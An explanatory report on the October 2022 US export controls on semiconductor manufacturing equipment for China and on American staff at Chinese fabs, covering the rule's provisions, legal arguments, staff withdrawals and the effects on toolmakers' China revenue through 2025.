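# The October 2022 US controls on chipmaking equipment for China and on American staff at Chinese chip plants

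## Chipmaking tools and the equipment rule of 7 October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted the supply of equipment to Chinese plants that make advanced chips. Five days later it began requiring Americans to get a licence before helping such plants, even with foreign-made tools. The rule that introduced both measures also restricted AI chips and supercomputers.

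A chip plant, or fab, makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines lay down films of material a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) thick, project a pattern onto them with light, etch away the material the pattern leaves exposed, and fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. Other machines check for defects. A wafer of advanced chips goes through hundreds of these steps. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, a chip is usually smaller than a postage stamp and has billions of components that store, move and process data.

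Logic chips do the computing. DRAM is a computer's working memory and loses its contents without power. NAND is flash memory, used for storage, and keeps data when the power is off. Engineers rank generations of logic chips by "node", a length such as 14 nanometres (nm), and smaller nodes are more advanced. DRAM also improves by shrinking, but NAND improves mostly by stacking more layers of memory cells, so no single number can define "advanced" for all three kinds of chip.

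Three Californian toolmakers matter most. Applied Materials has the broadest range, including deposition machines, which lay down films, and ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into the wafer. Lam Research makes deposition and etching machines. Before 2022 it had a worldwide monopoly on certain etchers for memory chips, according to a letter from two members of Congress, Lofgren and Padilla (2024). KLA specialises in inspection and measurement.

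US export law applies to a machine only if it is "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations, which cover commercial goods, software and technology that also have military uses. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) sets out the main tests. Anything in the United States qualifies, and so does anything of US origin, wherever it is. A foreign-made machine qualifies in most cases if more than 25% of it is controlled US content. BIS can also use a foreign direct product rule to cover foreign-made goods because US technology or software was used to make them. In October 2022 it wrote new rules of this kind for AI chips, supercomputers and 28 listed Chinese organisations, but none specifically for chipmaking machines. A Dutch or Japanese tool with little US content therefore stayed outside the equipment rule.

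Applied's own case shows how expensive it can be to get these tests wrong. From 2021 the company partly built ion implanters in Massachusetts, finished and tested them in South Korea, and shipped them to a restricted Chinese customer without a licence. Its trade staff reasoned that the Korean work had "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign goods. BIS answered that this test comes from customs law and does not appear in the EAR, and that the implanters had remained American throughout. BIS counted 56 violations involving about $126 million of equipment. In February 2026 Applied agreed to pay about $252 million, which BIS, in *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), called its second-highest penalty ever.

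### Limits before October 2022

Before 2018, American firms across the chip supply chain could sell a range of products and services in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. One buyer was Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker and the restricted customer in the Applied case. Between 2016 and 2020 it bought 180 machines from Applied for about $1.4 billion, and most of them needed no licence.

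That changed on 25 September 2020, when BIS wrote to Applied that certain items for SMIC now required one, because of the risk of diversion to military use. On 18 December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which exports need a special licence. The listing covered every item subject to the EAR, but the policy for granting licences was much milder than that suggests. As BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) lays out, only items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below faced a presumption of denial. Everything else got case-by-case review. (A presumption of denial, in the gloss of the law firm Faegre Drinker, in *SMIC, 60 More Entities Added to the Entity List* (2020), means that BIS will probably refuse unless the applicant makes a strong case that the deal will not harm national security.)

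SMIC was not yet making chips at 10 nm. A Commerce official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020) called the limit a "forward-looking technology redline" and said SMIC would certainly need an American tool to cross it. But BIS did not specify which items it regarded as "uniquely required", as the law firm Hughes Hubbard pointed out in *Commerce Adds Seventy-Seven Parties to Export Blacklist*. Since most machines in a fab can serve several nodes, the phrase was open to interpretation. The listing also bound suppliers only in their dealings with SMIC and its named affiliates, so a different Chinese company could plan the same fab and buy the same machines.

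In the summer of 2022 BIS began to close that second gap by sending letters to toolmakers. Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, told analysts that the government had instructed the company not to ship equipment for processes finer than 14 nm to China, and KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, disclosed a similar notice, as Asia Business Daily reported in *US Department of Commerce Orders China to Halt Exports of Semiconductor Equipment*. Applied also received a letter. According to Fox Business, in *Biden to hit China with broader curbs* (2022), the letters required a licence for equipment bound for Chinese factories with sub-14 nm processes. Such "is informed" letters take effect quickly because they skip the rule-writing process, but they bind only the companies that receive them. By September the Commerce Department was planning to turn them into a general rule.

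### The reasons BIS gave

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) based its argument on the military uses of advanced chips. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to improve autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence, and to model nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited China's declared aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and the use of AI surveillance against Chinese citizens. Chipmaking machines matter because they produce the chips that such systems run on, and BIS wrote that an ability to make them "indigenously within China" would itself be contrary to US interests.

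BIS based the controls on the capability of the fab instead of simply barring sales to military users. Its reason was "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the defence sector. If a supplier cannot tell which chips will end up in a missile programme, a control that depends on knowing the final user will miss many of them. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, told an industry advisory committee that the thresholds therefore apply to every organisation in China that exceeds them, whether or not it is on the Entity List.

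Kendler also insisted that economic considerations had played no part. White House officials, quoted by the law firm HSF Kramer, described the aim more broadly as keeping "as large a lead in technology as possible over rivals". The two accounts are compatible, but a rule that stops a purely commercial fab from making 14 nm phone chips follows directly from the White House's aim, and from Kendler's account only if one accepts the argument about military-civil fusion.

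BIS put the equipment provisions into force the day it released them, citing urgency, and invited comments afterwards. Goods already on the dock or in transit could proceed under the old terms if they left before 7 November.

### Entry 3B090

The first part of the equipment rule adds an entry, 3B090, to the Commerce Control List, where BIS describes controlled goods by technical specification. The entry covers eleven kinds of deposition machine, all of which lay down metals, or the thin layers around them, at very small dimensions.

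| Paragraph | What the machine can do |
|---|---|
| a.1 | Deposit cobalt by electroplating |
| a.2 | Fill a gap from the bottom up with cobalt or tungsten by chemical vapour deposition, leaving no void or seam larger than 3 nm |
| a.3 | Make a metal contact in one chamber, with a tungsten layer from an organometallic compound and a hydrogen plasma |
| a.4 | Make a metal contact under vacuum, with hydrogen and oxygen plasma treatments and a tungsten layer |
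| a.5 | Deposit cobalt selectively under vacuum, using a remote plasma generator and an ion filter in the first step |
| a.6 | Deposit cobalt 10 nm thick or less on top of copper or cobalt wiring by physical vapour deposition |
| a.7 | Deposit a "work function metal" by atomic layer deposition, from an organometallic aluminium compound and a titanium halide |
| a.8 | Make a metal contact under vacuum from titanium nitride or tungsten carbide and two differently deposited cobalt layers |
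| a.9 | Make copper wiring under vacuum with a cobalt or ruthenium layer and a copper layer |
| a.10 | Deposit a barrier or liner on selected areas only, from an organometallic compound |
| a.11 | Fill openings narrower than 40 nm, and more than five times as deep as wide, with tungsten or cobalt by atomic layer deposition, without voids, below 500 °C |

Contacts are the tiny metal plugs that join a transistor to the wiring above it. As they shrink, a void that was harmless in an older chip can block the current, so several entries cover tools that can fill a narrow hole completely. The work function metal in a.7 sets the voltage at which a transistor switches on.

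Entry 3B090 did not cover etchers, ion implanters or inspection tools, so Lam's etching machines and most of what KLA sells fell outside it. The machines it did cover needed a licence for any shipment to China, even to a plant producing only mature chips (those made with older processes, outside the rule's thresholds). The entry also covered specially designed parts, and BIS controlled the related software and technology too. The usual exception for replacement parts did not apply, and the only exception available was for US government agencies. BIS counted Hong Kong as part of China for this purpose, but not Macau.

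### Section 744.23

The second part, section 744.23 of the EAR, reaches far more goods. It is an end-use control: the licence requirement depends on what the item will be used for, so an item that appears nowhere on the Control List can still need a licence. As first issued, it applies to the development or production of chips at a fab in China that makes any of these:

- logic chips with a non-planar transistor architecture, or at a production node of 16/14 nm or less;
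- NAND chips with 128 layers or more;
- DRAM chips at a production node of 18 nm half-pitch or less.

Non-planar transistors, such as fin transistors, rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. The transistor criterion in the logic test does not depend on node names, which are partly marketing, so a fab that made fin transistors would meet it even if it called the process 22 nm. Half-pitch is half the distance between one repeated feature and the next, and it measures how tightly memory cells are packed. BIS later revised parts of this scheme, beginning with its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

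A supplier that knows a fab is over a threshold needs a licence to supply it with any item subject to the EAR, whether a controlled deposition machine or a pump or valve with no listing of its own. As the law firm Gibson Dunn explained in *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022), "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the fab is over the threshold, which BIS can infer from wilful blindness.

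If the supplier knows that an item will be used for chipmaking at a Chinese fab but does not know whether the fab is over a threshold, only items in product groups B to E of Category 3, the electronics chapter of the Control List, need a licence. These groups cover production and test equipment, materials, software and technology. The valve needs no licence under this provision, but an etching machine does, because even ordinary etchers are in group B, under entry 3B991. Most of the machines that Applied had sold SMIC without a licence were either 3B991 items or unlisted. Toolmakers therefore have to establish that the fab is below the thresholds or apply for a licence.

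The control also covers indirect use, so selling through a middleman does not remove the need for a licence. Kendler gave the example of a Chinese company that designs chips but has no fab. A supplier needs a licence to send that company an item if the supplier knows the item is ultimately for a restricted fab.

The boundary between one fab and the next therefore matters. In its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), guidance dated 28 October, BIS said that if a company campus has a 14 nm line in one building and a 28 nm line in another, each building is a separate facility. Suppose an American toolmaker wants to sell an ordinary 3B991 etcher for the 28 nm line, which makes flat transistors. Section 744.23 does not require a licence if the toolmaker has checked that the machine is going to the 28 nm building and that nothing in that building is over a threshold. If the toolmaker cannot find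 out what the receiving building makes, it needs a licence.

If both lines are in the same building, the whole building is over the threshold, and the etcher needs a licence even though nobody intends to use it on a 14 nm chip. The valve needs one too. A 3B090 machine would need a licence in either layout, and so would every item subject to the EAR if the campus belonged to a listed company such as SMIC. Buildings that only assemble, test or package finished chips do not count as fabs, provided the work there does not change the technology level.

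Applying the rule building by building let Chinese companies keep buying equipment for their older lines and gave them a reason to house those lines separately. It also put a heavy burden on suppliers, who have to work out from outside what happens in each building, though several may share an address and an owner. BIS suggested using public information, market data, customer statements and the capability of the item itself as evidence. If the fab's owner later moved the etcher next door to the 14 nm line, that transfer within China would need its own licence, but the original seller might never hear of it.

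A third prohibition restricts Chinese toolmaking. Any item subject to the EAR needs a licence if the supplier knows it will be used in China to develop or produce chipmaking equipment, parts or components covered by any of six list entries. The prohibition has no node threshold. One of the six entries, 3B991, includes machines for printing patterns smaller than 2,500 nm, which the industry achieved decades ago. A Chinese company building machines for mature chips therefore lost licence-free access to American components, although a Chinese fab making those same chips could still buy most finished American machines. Kendler said the intent was to restrict Chinese toolmakers, but conceded that the paragraph as written also covered foreign toolmakers with factories in China. BIS would handle the difference through licensing.

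### Licensing policy and expected applications

BIS set a presumption of denial for licence applications under both 3B090 and section 744.23. If the end user in China is headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, BIS instead reviews the application case by case, weighing the level of technology, the customers and the compliance plans. The allied countries include South Korea and Taiwan, whose chipmakers Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all had fabs in China. BIS also confirmed in October that it had issued authorisations "in limited circumstance" to let operations continue.

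Under section 744.23, the exception covers only fabs that the supplier knows to be over a threshold. Shipments to a fab of unknown capability, or to a toolmaker's factory in China, face the presumption of denial regardless of who owns the site. No licence exceptions are available under the section.

BIS expected only 50 extra licence applications a year for 3B090 and 25 for the fab and toolmaking provisions of section 744.23, compared with 1,600 for the new controls on advanced chips and computers. The 25 looks low, since Applied had filed more than 100 applications for SMIC alone between 2020 and 2022. BIS did not explain how it reached its figures. A plausible explanation is that it expected most suppliers to stop selling to advanced Chinese fabs rather than file applications that would probably fail. If so, the forecast measures how often companies would apply for licences and is a poor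 guide to how much trade the rule would stop.

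## The US-person rule and the departure of American staff, from October 2022

Some of the engineers who maintained Dutch and Japanese machines in China were American. US law can bind Americans wherever they work, even when it does not cover the machines they work on. BIS used that power in section 744.6(c)(2) of the EAR, which took effect on 12 October 2022.

### What the section covers

Under the rule, a "US person" needs a licence to ship an item that is not subject to the EAR to or within China, to help bring about such a shipment, or to service such an item. US persons include US citizens, permanent residents, protected individuals such as refugees, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone who is in the United States at the time. An American toolmaker's Korean subsidiary is not a US person if it is organised under Korean law, but its American managers are.

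The Bureau of Industry and Security first wrote the section to cover the same range of items as the equipment rule. An American who knows that a fab is over a threshold needs a licence for every item, while an American who does not know what the fab makes needs a licence only for items that fit the descriptions in groups B to E of Category 3. Anything that fits entry 3B090, or the related software or technology, needs a licence regardless of who in China receives it.

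Suppose an American engineer works for a Japanese toolmaker and repairs one of its etching machines in a Chinese fab that makes 14 nm logic chips. The machine and its spare parts are Japanese and outside the EAR, so the toolmaker needed no US licence to sell it. Under the 2022 text, the engineer needs a US licence to repair the machine and another to approve the shipment of a spare part from Osaka. A Japanese colleague who lives in Japan can do both jobs without a licence. As with equipment sales, whether the American engineer needs a licence can depend on the building. She can work without one in a building that she has checked is below the thresholds, but not in one whose output she cannot establish.

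These applications also faced a presumption of denial, with a similar exception for fabs owned by American and allied companies. BIS expected the provision on shipments to advanced fabs to add five applications a year.

### The legal argument

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs the President to control what Americans do in connection with nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants that make the ingredients of chemical weapons, foreign maritime nuclear projects and foreign military intelligence services. In January 2021, BIS amended its regulations in line with this list, which does not include chips.

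Before October 2022, these controls generally applied only to Americans who knew that they were contributing to one of the listed uses. BIS argued that military-civil fusion had weakened that test. It therefore relied on a provision that lets it "inform" Americans that an activity needs a licence because it *could* involve support for a listed use. BIS can inform people individually or by public notice, and it chose public notice. It reasoned that because advanced chips are useful in designing weapons, support for a fab that makes them could be support for weapons, even when nobody can trace a particular chip.

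BIS cited as evidence two supercomputers that China's National University of Defense Technology had built with American processors, and which BIS believed had been used in nuclear explosive work. This shows a military use for fast computers, but not that any particular Chinese fab was supplying a weapons programme. BIS did not claim to know that every fab over the thresholds was doing so.

The wording of the Act leaves this step open to objection, because it refers to activities relating to "specific" devices, missiles and so on. A commercial fab making phone chips has only a distant connection to any specific missile. And if it is enough that a product could help a weapons programme, much of Chinese high technology might qualify. BIS's reasoning partly meets the objection, because BIS limited the notice to the most advanced chips, which it said had more significant military uses, and to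 a country whose policy makes the ordinary test of knowledge hard to apply. It is still fair to ask how remote a possibility the word "could" should cover.

Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, described the change in approach but did not call it unlawful. He explained in *Kevin Wolf's Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee* that the older controls were largely for items more directly related to weapons, while the 2022 controls responded to strategic threats from particular countries.

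The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), the main American chip industry group, quoted the same list of weapons in its comments to BIS but used it to make a different complaint. The Act also requires the President to seek other governments' cooperation when imposing such controls, and the United States had imposed these alone. The association argued that if allies did not follow, foreign engineers would do the work that Americans had to give up, and foreign companies would earn the money. It noted that Dutch and Japanese law already gave those governments similar powers. If the two governments would not use these powers, it wanted BIS to license Americans temporarily for civilian work that foreign suppliers could do equally well.

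This is a stronger argument about effectiveness than about legality. The Act directs the President to seek cooperation but does not require him to secure it before acting, and the association acknowledged that the government had made serious attempts. The association also objected that BIS had not published a draft for comment. BIS had already explained in the rule that the Act exempts export controls from the requirement to do so, as does a general exception for military and foreign affairs.

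### The toolmakers withdraw

Toolmakers often station engineers at a customer's fab to fine-tune the machines. In the week the section took effect, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research began or prepared to pull staff out of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's most advanced maker of memory chips, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. KLA and Lam were withdrawing dozens of support staff from YMTC and had paused machine upgrades there, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*.

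Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, later confirmed publicly that the company had "ceased shipments and support as required" (Tech Wire Asia, *US chip ban on China may cost Lam Research a staggering US$2.5bn*, 2022). Lam also told its US employees not to serve customers in China until further notice, and KLA stopped servicing Chinese lines that make advanced chips, according to S&P Global.

The US-person rule was only one possible reason for these withdrawals. The equipment rule covered the American parts and technology that the engineers used, so the companies would have had to stop much of the work even if every engineer had been foreign. BIS had also just put YMTC on its "unverified list", which restricts purchases of American technology. Bloomberg could not establish which measure had prompted the companies to act.

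The new section's effect is easier to see at foreign toolmakers. Pan, Cao and Qu reported in *Tech war*, for the South China Morning Post, that ASML, the Dutch company with a world monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, was restricting its US staff from serving Chinese clients. Asia Times, citing a Taiwanese report, said that American engineers from Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, had started to leave Chinese fabs. If a foreign company's machine was outside the EAR, its Dutch or Japanese engineers could keep working on it, and only its American engineers had to stop.

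### Naura and YMTC

Naura, China's leading toolmaker, also told its American employees in China to stop taking part in the development of components and machinery, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in TelecomLead's *China's YMTC asks US employees to leave due to chip export restrictions*. This may have been more than the rule required, because section 744.6(c)(2) covers shipping, helping to ship and servicing, but does not mention designing machines. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that the section also had no counterpart to the ban in section 744.23 on supplying Chinese toolmakers.

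Naura still had reason to be cautious. BIS answered the association's point in October 2023, saying that an American who ships foreign-made items for use in Chinese toolmaking might need a licence under section 744.6, depending on the item and its use. It added that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for directing Americans to do such work.

On 24 October the Financial Times reported that YMTC had asked Americans in core technical posts to leave. Reuters' *China's YMTC asks core U.S. employees to leave* (2022) attributes the report to four people close to the company and adds that it was unclear how many citizens and green card holders would have to go. Several had already left. TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory's Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (2022) draws on the same report but gives a milder account, in which YMTC "allowed" a number of core employees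 to resign. The departures may have mattered more than their number suggests, because some of those who left had been important to YMTC's advances in NAND, according to Thubron in *Chinese chipmaker YMTC is asking American employees to leave the company*.

Simon Yang, YMTC's long-serving chief executive and a US passport holder, had stepped down shortly before BIS announced the controls. The claim that his exit was linked to growing pressure from Washington rests on two unnamed people cited in Fudzilla's *Yangtze Memory Technologies forces US employees to leave*, which retells the Financial Times report. They may be right, since toolmakers had been receiving letters from BIS that summer, but Yang cannot have resigned to comply with a rule that BIS had not yet issued.

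### Did all the Americans leave?

No public register shows how many Americans worked for Chinese chip companies. In the firmest count, the Wall Street Journal searched filings and official websites and found 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed companies. Jeong's *What about US export controls* reports that most were chief executives, vice presidents or other top officers. Mezha.Media reported that almost all had spent years at chip companies or toolmakers in Silicon Valley.

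The true total must be larger, because the count left out ordinary engineers, permanent residents and unlisted companies, which then included YMTC. *US restricts Sea Turtles in chip industry* (Manners, 2022) summarises a Nikkei report that hundreds of executives and engineers in China's chip industry held US citizenship. "Sea turtles" is a Chinese nickname for people who come home after studying or working abroad.

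Gordon (2022) wrote in Fortune the day after the section took effect that the rule might mean these people had to choose between their job and their citizenship. Giving up citizenship was not a quick solution. Pandaily's *Chinese-American Executives of Chinese Semiconductor Makers Face Challenges Amid Restrictions from U.S* quoted industry executives who said many had families and property in the United States. Those who gave up citizenship would also still have faced limits on sharing what they knew. BIS later warned that anyone who had acquired controlled technology or source code in the United States, American or not, could need a licence to release it to Chinese nationals.

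According to some accounts in October 2022, all American staff in China's chip industry were quitting at once. Pandaily traced part of the story to a Twitter user who had posted chat messages saying that American teams at many large Chinese chipmakers were going to be evacuated. Headlines added to this impression. Fox Business' *Chinese chip maker fires all American workers* was about YMTC alone, and the article itself described a request to Americans in core technical posts.

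The better-sourced reports do not show a mass resignation of American staff. Many of the people who left Chinese fabs in mid-October worked for foreign toolmakers, which withdrew them. Naura told its American employees to stop certain work but did not tell them to leave the company. YMTC was still asking people to leave twelve days after the US-person rule took effect. Many of the toolmakers' support staff did leave YMTC, and a smaller but unknown number of YMTC's own employees also left.

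### The guidance of 28 October

Four days after the news from YMTC, BIS published guidance that made the rule much narrower than many companies had feared. The rule covered Americans who authorised a shipment, delivered the item or serviced it. It did not cover clerical work, such as arranging transport or preparing financial documents, or people who merely carried out someone else's decision to ship. It also did not cover development or production work that was not directly related to supplying or servicing specific items for an advanced fab. These exclusions applied only if there was no evidence that the person knew of a violation.

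The exclusion for development and production work matters most for people on a Chinese company's own staff. An American at YMTC who designed memory cells, but did not approve equipment deliveries or repair machines, would seem to fall outside the section, unlike one who ran the maintenance team. Some of the people YMTC had asked to leave might therefore have been able to stay. TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* similarly concluded that the rules would probably affect fewer Americans than first feared.

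The guidance did not relax the older ban on supporting weapons, which covers any job that an American knows may assist a listed use. A cell designer who learned that the chips were for a missile programme would still be breaking the law.

Managers were in a harder position than designers, because approving shipments is often part of their job. In its October 2023 replies to comments, BIS said that managers need a licence if their oversight involves deciding on restricted shipments. It would judge executives by what they knew or should have known, and keeping information from them to avoid the rule could be a violation. BIS advised Americans at foreign companies to work out whether the rule applied to them, and then either stay out of restricted transactions or get a licence.

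### The 2023 exemption and the rule in 2026

The guidance did not help the American engineer at the Japanese toolmaker, since the rule covered repairing machines. In the October 2023 revision, BIS exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, unless the company's majority owner is based in China or another restricted country. BIS was responding to a commenter who had called the restriction extremely broad and worried about multinational companies' sites in China. The original rule had also given allied companies a reason not to hire Americans, while letting those companies do the same work with other staff.

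The exemption covers individuals but not companies. An American toolmaker is itself a US person, so it still needs a licence even though its engineers no longer need their own. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) described the revision as ensuring that US companies could not support advanced chipmaking in China. The table shows who needs a US licence to service a foreign-made machine not subject to the EAR in a Chinese-owned 14 nm fab.

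| Engineer | From 12 October 2022 | After the 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese citizen living in Japan, at a Japanese toolmaker | No licence | No licence |
| American at a Japanese toolmaker | Licence | No licence |
| American at an American toolmaker | Licence | None for the engineer, but the company needs one |
| American on the fab's own staff | Licence | Licence |

Whether an American freelancer needs a licence depends on the client. The freelancer can service a machine for a Japanese toolmaker without one, but needs one to do the same work for the Chinese fab.

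The exemption was still in force on 13 August 2026, according to eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, the US government's online text of the regulation. BIS had last amended the section in January 2025. By then the section covered Macau and all the countries under a US arms embargo as well as China. Its provisions on fabs applied only to those whose owner or ultimate parent is based in one of these places, which excludes Samsung's fab in China, for example. Shipping certain listed machines still needs a licence whoever receives them, but servicing them needs one only at an advanced fab.

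The presumption of denial still applies to Chinese companies, except that BIS reviews an application case by case if an item outside the licence requirement can do the same job. This exception resembles what the industry association had asked for.

### The effect on Chinese expertise

Most of what observers wrote about the loss of skills was prediction. A month after the rule took effect, RSIS (2022), a Singapore school of international studies, argued that the departures might be irreversible and might worsen a shortage that a Chinese white paper had put at about 250,000 specialists. A few hundred departing Americans would add little to a shortage of that size, so any serious damage would have to come from losing unusual experience, such as that of the NAND engineers at YMTC. RSIS also noted that some American specialists had already left because of China's Covid restrictions, so a simple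 count of departures would overstate the rule's effect.

In the last three months of 2022, YMTC lost American employees and its toolmakers' support, and BIS put it on the Entity List. Its later output reflects all three, so its results cannot isolate the effect of any one of them either.

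## Sales of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, October 2022 to late 2026

The toolmakers that withdrew engineers from Chinese fabs in October 2022 also stopped shipping machines to those fabs. Applied Materials (2022) was the first to estimate the lost sales. On 12 October, with less than three weeks left in its financial quarter, it forecast that the rule would cut the quarter's sales by $250 million to $550 million. The loss came to about $280 million, according to Applied Materials' *Q4 Fiscal 2022 Earnings Call* (2022). Total sales for the quarter still reached a record of nearly $6.75 billion, partly because scarce parts arrived in time for Applied to finish other orders.

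For the fiscal year to October 2023, Applied expected to lose up to $2.5 billion in sales and hoped to reduce that to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion. Lam Research forecast a loss of $2 billion to $2.5 billion in sales for calendar 2023, according to the transcript in AllMind's *LRCX Q1 2023 Earnings Call*. KLA's *Letter to Shareholders* (2022) estimated the smallest loss, $600 million to $900 million for 2023, with service work making up 10% to 15% of it.

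The table compares these forecasts with the estimates in *Summary of Tech Controls* by Rhodium Group, a research firm. Rhodium took revenue from China and total revenue from the latest annual reports at the time, which covered fiscal 2021 for Applied and fiscal 2022 for Lam and KLA.

| | Applied | Lam | KLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's forecast loss | up to $2.5bn | $2.0bn to $2.5bn | $0.6bn to $0.9bn |
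| As a share of China revenue | 2.5 ÷ 7.54 = 33% | 2.0 to 2.5 ÷ 5.41 = 37% to 46% | 0.6 to 0.9 ÷ 2.66 = 23% to 34% |
| As a share of total revenue | 2.5 ÷ 23.06 = 11% | 2.0 to 2.5 ÷ 17.23 = 12% to 15% | 0.6 to 0.9 ÷ 9.21 = 7% to 10% |
| Rhodium: Chinese-owned fabs only | $666m | $478m | $235m |
| Rhodium: all fabs in China | $2,409m | $1,730m | $850m |

Rhodium assumed that each toolmaker would lose about 8.8% of its China revenue, because Chinese-owned fabs with processes of 22 nm or finer had that share of China's chipmaking capacity. Its higher estimate, 32%, also includes foreign-owned fabs, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix. Rhodium chose 22 nm because it is the last generation with flat transistors, so a fab at that level could not upgrade without crossing the rule's threshold.

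The companies expected to lose much more. Applied's finance chief, Brice Hill, told analysts that the $2.5 billion covered only Chinese-owned customers, as AllMind's *AMAT Q4 2022 Earnings Call* records, so Rhodium's comparable figure is $666 million. Part of the gap comes from Rhodium's method, since advanced fabs that are still expanding buy far more equipment than their capacity suggests. Rhodium acknowledged this and used the fabs' expected spending in 2023 to make a second estimate, a loss of $2.8 billion for all American toolmakers. That was still only about half of what the three companies forecast between them.

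Differences in what the companies counted may explain the rest of the gap. Applied counted orders from every affected customer, including some that had not yet established that their technology was below the thresholds. Those orders also needed licences, so some of the $2.5 billion was probably mature-chip business waiting for paperwork. Similarly, Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that by April 2023 KLA had received clarification from the government and could resume some shipments it had written off.

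Hill also expected some customers to change their technology to stay under the thresholds. Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials* speculated that SMIC might develop a 17 nm process, or that YMTC might make NAND with fewer layers, though either change would be slow and expensive. A 17 nm process would also need flat transistors to fall outside the rule.

### China revenue since the rule

The next table gives China revenue for selected periods. Applied's fiscal year ends in late October, and Lam's and KLA's end in June. Several figures come from the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, which draws on data the committee collected from the three American companies, ASML and Tokyo Electron. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) gives the report's date, 7 October 2025, and the report's figure for Applied's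 2024 China share. Amounts marked "about" are calculated from published percentages.

| Company | Period | China revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | Fiscal 2021 | $7.5bn | 33% |
| Applied | Fiscal 2024 | about $9.8bn | 36% |
| Applied | Fiscal 2025, systems and services only | under $8bn | 28% |
| Applied | November 2023 to January 2024 | about $2.9bn | 45% |
| Applied | November 2024 to January 2025 | $2.2bn | 31% |
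| Applied | August to October 2025 | about $2.0bn | 29% |
| Lam | Fiscal 2022 | $5.4bn | 31% |
| Lam | Fiscal 2023 | about $4.4bn | 26% |
| Lam | Fiscal 2024 | about $6.3bn | 42% |
| Lam | October to December 2024 | $1.4bn | 31% |
| KLA | Fiscal 2022 | $2.7bn | 29% |
| KLA | July to September 2022 | about $0.8bn | 31% |

Lam's China revenue fell by about $1 billion in fiscal 2023, although the October 2022 rule was in force for less than nine months of that year. The rule was not the only cause. Demand for memory chips had slumped, and Lam expected industry spending on fab equipment to drop by more than 20% in 2023, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. BIS also put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022. But Lam's China revenue shrank by about a fifth while its worldwide revenue stayed at roughly $17 billion, so the decline had a cause specific to China,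 most likely the October rule.

Chinese orders then surged. In fiscal 2024, Lam's revenue from China was about $0.9 billion higher than in the last year before the rule, and Applied's was about $2.3 billion higher than in fiscal 2021. The five toolmakers together sold $38 billion of equipment and services to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Measured by total revenue from China, other Chinese orders had more than replaced the lost sales within two years.

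### Where the replacement orders came from

Much of the new business was in tools for making mature chips, which the October rule had left largely unrestricted. KLA said in April 2023 that its mature-chip customers, including those in China, were investing more than it had expected. According to Hill, tools for these older processes already made up most of Applied's China business before the rule.

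Demand also grew because Chinese chipmakers rushed to stockpile machines in case Washington imposed further controls, according to Lim (2025) in *The U.S.'s chipmaking sector is ringing the alarm about Washington's chip war*. The toolmakers' figures don't separate these purchases from ordinary expansion, and a single order can serve both purposes. For example, a company planning a 28 nm fab for 2026 might buy its etchers in 2024 in case they are restricted later.

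Lam's sales to Chinese companies already on a US restriction list fell by about $900 million between fiscal 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, its sales to customers that Washington restricted only later grew from roughly $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion, or from about 10% to about 52% of its China revenue. Three such customers, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers. The committee regards them as part of a covert network of fabs working for Huawei. BIS put them on the Entity List in December 2024.

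The committee suggested that Lam may have redirected sales from restricted companies to substitute customers, though it neither investigated nor alleged lawbreaking by any toolmaker. Lam's figures fit that suggestion, but they would look much the same if new fabs had reached the stage of buying equipment. Under either explanation, it would be a mistake to treat all of the replacement sales as harmless mature-chip business.

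Trade with SMIC also continued under licence. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. BIS approved 110 and refused 22, and the others were pending or had been returned. The committee thought the approved machines were very likely not advanced.

### The decline in 2025 and the AI boom

Applied's China revenue peaked at 45% of its total revenue in the quarter to January 2024 and had fallen to 29% by late 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Applied Materials Stock Fell Over 4% After Hours Despite Q4 Beat*. China revenue also fell by about a third in dollars, so growth elsewhere does not explain the whole drop in share.

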